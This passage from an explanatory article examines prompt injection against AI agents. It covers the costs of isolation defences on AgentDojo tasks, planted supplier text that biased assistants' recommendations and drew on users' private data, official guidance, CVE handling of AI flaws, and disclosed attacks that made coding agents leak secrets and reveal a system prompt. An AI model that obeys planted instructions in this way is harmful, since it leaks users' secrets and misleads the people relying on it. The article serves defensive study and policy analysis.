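| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

FIDES let the agent complete some of the tasks that the policies had blocked, except in travel, where the policies already allowed most actions and GPT-4o handled the variables badly. In banking, though, an agent capable of nearly all the tasks could complete only about half of them safely.

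One reply from designers is that more capable models lose less performance to these defenses. FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, up from 41 percent with GPT-4o, and the strongest models lost the least under CaMeL. Better models can reduce failures caused by poor planning, but many of the banking tasks failed because they told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies exist to forbid. A more capable model would have to fail those tasks too. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured CaMeL without policies, so the 13.4 points their strongest models lost are only part of the loss under full protection.

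Beurer-Kellner and colleagues largely accept the objection. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they propose building agents for particular jobs, with only the freedom each job needs. How much people would lose depends on the job. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks and found that the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads in only 5 percent of office tasks, but in about 43 percent of banking and Slack tasks. An assistant that finds, summarizes and files things could therefore work under strict limits without much loss, but one that takes instructions from colleagues in a chat would lose much more unless its developers decided which colleagues to trust and for what.

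### When the answer itself is false

Every design discussed here limits actions, but a hostile text can do harm without one. Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarizes the user's latest emails and sends the summary to a colleague. FIDES ensures that no email can change the recipient or add a step, but an email can still cause the quarantined model to return an empty summary, which the agent will send. A stricter policy could require the content to be trusted as well, but then the agent could never send a summary of outside mail. Meta excludes misinformation in answers from its rule, and OpenAI warns in its help page *Lockdown Mode* that planted text can still affect a response's accuracy.

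Recommendations are vulnerable in the same way. In further tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 played the user and five other models each played the assistant. A supplier's planted text made the assistant recommend the supplier's option more often in all 15 combinations of assistant and test environment. In one environment, the average rate rose from 47.9 to 85.4 percent. The assistants also used the user's private information, which they were allowed to see, to support that option. CaMeL would probably not prevent this, because its planner would write a program to read the offers and recommend one, and the quarantined model would make that recommendation after reading the supplier's text.

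A user who acts on a misled agent's output may do what the software prevented the agent from doing. An assistant that can't make payments can still falsely report that a supplier has new bank details, and an employee may then pay the wrong account. Asking for human approval doesn't help if the approver's only information is the same false summary.

Isolation reduces the problem when there are several sources. A system could have a separate model extract the price and delivery date from each supplier's offer, then compare the figures with ordinary code. A supplier could still lie about its own price, but its text could not affect how the system treats the other suppliers' offers. But if the user wants to know what one email from a stranger says, there is no second source to compare it with, and the only sure check is to read the email.

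## What official guidance and vulnerability reporting now assume

In 1994, CIAC reassured the public that displaying a message does not execute it. The agencies and standards bodies that now advise on AI agents assume that some message will eventually mislead the agent that reads it, but they differ on how much freedom an agent should still have.

### Planning for a misled model

David C tells organisations to treat prompt injection as a residual risk, one that remains after sensible precautions. No product removes it, so buyers should be wary of any supplier that claims to "stop" it. Most of the protection should come from ordinary software that limits what the system can do. Marking outside text as data can make attacks harder, but blocking known phrases is a poor defence because an attacker can always reword an instruction.

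David C also recommends logging enough to notice an attack, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. An attacker will probably need several tries, so failed tool calls may reveal an attack early. An attacker who practises elsewhere leaves no such failed calls, though the log would still help investigators afterwards.

If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C writes, the job may not suit a language model. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* notes that even one of the article's milder safeguards, apparently the rule about dropping to the sender's privileges, would by David C's own account "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

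In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, including the NCSC, published stricter advice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC et al., 2026) tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also tells organisations to consider whether some repetitive work needs to be done at all. In one example, a phishing email causes an agent monitoring the inbox to download malware.

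Taken literally, this advice would rule out most email agents, because almost any working inbox contains something sensitive. The agencies do not oppose AI, and in July ASD (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting it to improve their security. But the joint guidance prioritises reversibility and containment over efficiency until standards mature. Reversibility helps when an agent deletes a file, but not when it sends one to a stranger.

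OWASP, a nonprofit foundation known for its lists of common software risks, published a new top ten for language model applications in August. Prompt injection came first for the third year running, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that it would not have made the list on incident numbers alone. The ranking is therefore better evidence of what practitioners fear than of how often attacks succeed. OWASP says few successful attacks reach public databases because companies work hard to prevent injection. That may be right, but reported incidents would also be low if few people were attacking, and the searches of web pages found mostly crude attempts.

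Excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth to third on the organization's list. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in an OWASP statement (2026) that security must assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and control what it can reach and do.

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, covers an AI system from design to disposal. It was issued as technical specification TS 104 223 in April 2025 and became a European standard, EN 304 223, that December. The introduction names indirect prompt injection as one of the risks that distinguish AI from other software, but the requirements are general. For example, developers and operators must grant an AI system only the permissions it needs, and operators must log what it does. ETSI also asks them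 to recognise that "a higher level of risk will remain" whatever controls they apply.

### Disagreements and legal force

All four sets of advice favour narrow permissions, but they differ more on which other safeguards to trust. David C prefers safeguards that do not depend on a language model, whereas the joint guidance also recommends filters that search for malicious instructions and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. An attacker might mislead that second agent too. The agencies present these measures as layers among many and say that controls on input only "partially mitigate" the risks, so they and David C differ mostly in emphasis.

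The joint guidance also relies heavily on human approval, which it reserves for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. This should produce fewer requests than asking about every command. The guidance says designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary. That is a sensible precaution because a misled agent could decide that its next step was routine.

| Guidance | Intended readers | Advice on risky uses | Status |
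|---|---|---|---|
| David C, December 2025 | Security professionals | Consider not using a language model | Advice |
| ETSI, December 2025 | Developers and operators | Assess and document the risks before building | Voluntary standard |
| ASD's ACSC and partners, May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Advice |
| OWASP, August 2026 | Developers and security staff | Minimise tools and permissions | Advice |

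None of these documents is binding by itself. ETSI's standard uses "shall" for many requirements, but they bind only organisations that adopt the standard or accept it in a contract, unless a law refers to it. European countries had until 30 September 2026 to make it a national standard, which does not make it law. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation related to it. Separate legal duties may still apply, and ETSI points out that developers can count as providers under the EU's AI Act.

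### A catalogue organised by version

Security teams track software flaws through CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an international catalogue that gives each publicly known flaw a number. A typical entry lists the product, the versions that contain the flaw and the version that fixes it. Scanning software can compare the catalogue with a company's programs and report which ones need an update.

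Some prompt injection flaws fit this system well. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes an October 2026 entry for GitLab, a program for managing software projects. Under certain conditions, a logged-in user could insert text into an AI agent's instructions and possibly make the agent run commands. The entry lists three ranges of affected versions, so a company running version 19.4.1 can see that it needs 19.4.2.

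A model's general tendency to obey text is much harder to record. Every current model has it to some degree, so no entry could name a version that removes it. An update might reduce an attack's success rate from 5 percent to 1 percent, but the catalogue has no good way to describe a version as less affected. The danger also depends on what each customer lets the agent do. A company that runs a model as an online service can also change it without giving customers anything to install, but this does not prevent an entry. EchoLeak received one even though Microsoft fixed it on its own servers.

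According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), a working group had drafted a playbook by 1 October 2025 on when AI flaws, including prompt injection, should receive CVE numbers. The group stressed that most problems arise in the applications built on models, not in the models themselves. This suggests a workable rule of giving numbers to flaws that developers can fix in the application. For example, if an application leaks data through an image in an answer, the developer can close that route, and a CVE entry can record when it did. The model's tendency to follow instructions in a stranger's email would remain a known weakness without its own number.

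A companion catalogue of weaknesses already includes building prompts in a way that leaves a model unable to distinguish users' text from developers' instructions. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists 29 CVE entries that cited this weakness by mid-November 2026. For comparison, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) counts 48,171 new CVE entries of all kinds in 2025. The 29 entries are a minimum count of prompt injection flaws, because people can file such flaws under other weaknesses.

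The newest of the 29 entries concerns a chat assistant in a product called OpsTree REMS. Logged-in users could get the assistant to reveal its hidden system prompt. This is close to the general tendency, but the entry attributes it to one product, in versions up to 1.0.0.

### Paid findings without public notices

In 2026, security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed attacks on three programming agents: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Two Johns Hopkins University researchers assisted, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. All three can run within GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on software projects. They read text that outsiders can write, such as bug reports and the titles of proposed changes. Text Guan planted there made the agents reveal access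 keys and other secrets, in some cases in a comment anyone could read.

All three companies paid for the findings, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE number, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Anthropic received its report in October 2025, raised the severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, paid $100 and updated the security advice in its documentation. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first dismissed the Copilot finding as a "known issue" that it could not reproduce, then paid $500 in March. Google paid an undisclosed amount.

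Guan said in The Register's *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that some users were certainly "pinned to a vulnerable version", meaning their projects specify an old version and do not update automatically. Without an advisory, these users might never find out that their version is vulnerable.

The Next Web quotes no company's reason for staying silent. GitHub's phrase "known issue" suggests one, that a company may see no need for a new notice about familiar behaviour. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* is a weak source, an article reposted without its author's name, but it offers the closest thing to an explanation for Anthropic's silence. It reports that Anthropic's documentation describes the review tool as not hardened against prompt injection and meant for trusted input. On this view, a project that lets the tool read strangers' proposals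 is using it in a way Anthropic never supported.

The CVE Program similarly advises against assigning a CVE number if untrusted input can reach the software only in an installation that is unsupported or has little real-world importance. This is reasonable for a program that someone has set up in an unusual way, but less convincing for a tool that reviews proposed changes, because anyone can propose a change to a public project.

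Another explanation, from The Next Web, is that nobody has agreed how to disclose flaws that come from a model's behaviour and have only partial remedies. But Guan's complaint was about people using old versions, which is the situation CVE entries are best suited to. An entry could have named those versions and explained that the newer ones reduced the risk without eliminating it. Three flaws in Anthropic's software for connecting models to Git have CVE numbers, so the company's products are not exempt from the system.

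The practice may become more consistent if AI companies help run the programme, as the US agency CISA wants. OWASP weighed its latest ranking against thousands of recorded incidents, but flaws that companies resolve privately, without publishing a notice, are likely to be missing from such records.

### Advice for people whose agents read their mail

In the 1990s, response teams advised the public to read freely but not run unknown attachments, which gave people a test they could apply to every message. In the new guidance, however, David C wrote for security professionals, the five countries' agencies wrote for government and industry, and ETSI directs its standard "solely to professionals". Most protections that suppliers offer to individuals, such as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, are optional.

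The advice to organisations translates fairly well to households. A cautious person might let an assistant summarise an email account that receives only newsletters, but keep it away from the one that receives bank letters and password resets. If the assistant has to read the important account, the person could withhold permission to send or delete anything. It is best to make these decisions when connecting the assistant, because afterwards its owner no longer chooses which messages it opens.

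People should still be cautious about opening attachments, even when an assistant describes the message as legitimate, because the sender may have written that description.

The new advice should age better in one respect than the old, which became dangerous when mail programs changed. If models become much harder to mislead, people who still assume the worst will lose some convenience but won't be exposed to attack.

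### Who has to act

ETSI divides responsibility most clearly. Developers create or adapt the AI system, system operators deploy it, and end-users use it. When developers find a threat they cannot resolve, they must tell the operators, who must tell the end-users. Developers must also provide security updates "where possible", notify operators of them, and have contingency plans for when no update can help. End-users have almost no duties beyond helping to protect sensitive data. ETSI made them a separate category because it expects the other groups to inform and protect them.

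Under these rules, a company that connects a programming agent to a public project is the operator and must restrict what the agent can reach. The agent's developer has duties too. A sentence in its documentation might count as a warning about an unresolved threat, but it would also have to tell users of old versions about a security update. With a consumer assistant, the same company usually builds and runs the service, so it has both sets of duties. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a more awkward case, because employers decide which files it can search but only Microsoft could repair the flaws behind EchoLeak.

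The joint guidance addresses the organisations that use agents as well as those that make them. The agencies advise them to define legal accountability in their policies and decide who is responsible for errors, but acknowledge that it may be difficult to establish what went wrong. In one of their scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each step. If several agents contributed to a decision, investigators may be unable to tell which agent or design choice caused the error.

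Human approval can also shift responsibility in practice to the person who gives it. An employee who approves a harmful payment seems to have caused the loss, even if the request came with a false summary and followed 50 harmless ones. ETSI places part of the burden on developers or operators, who must design and verify technical measures that make human oversight effective when it is one of the safeguards. ETSI also recommends that they help users contain the damage after an incident and set out the arrangements in contracts, but it doesn't decide who should bear the loss.
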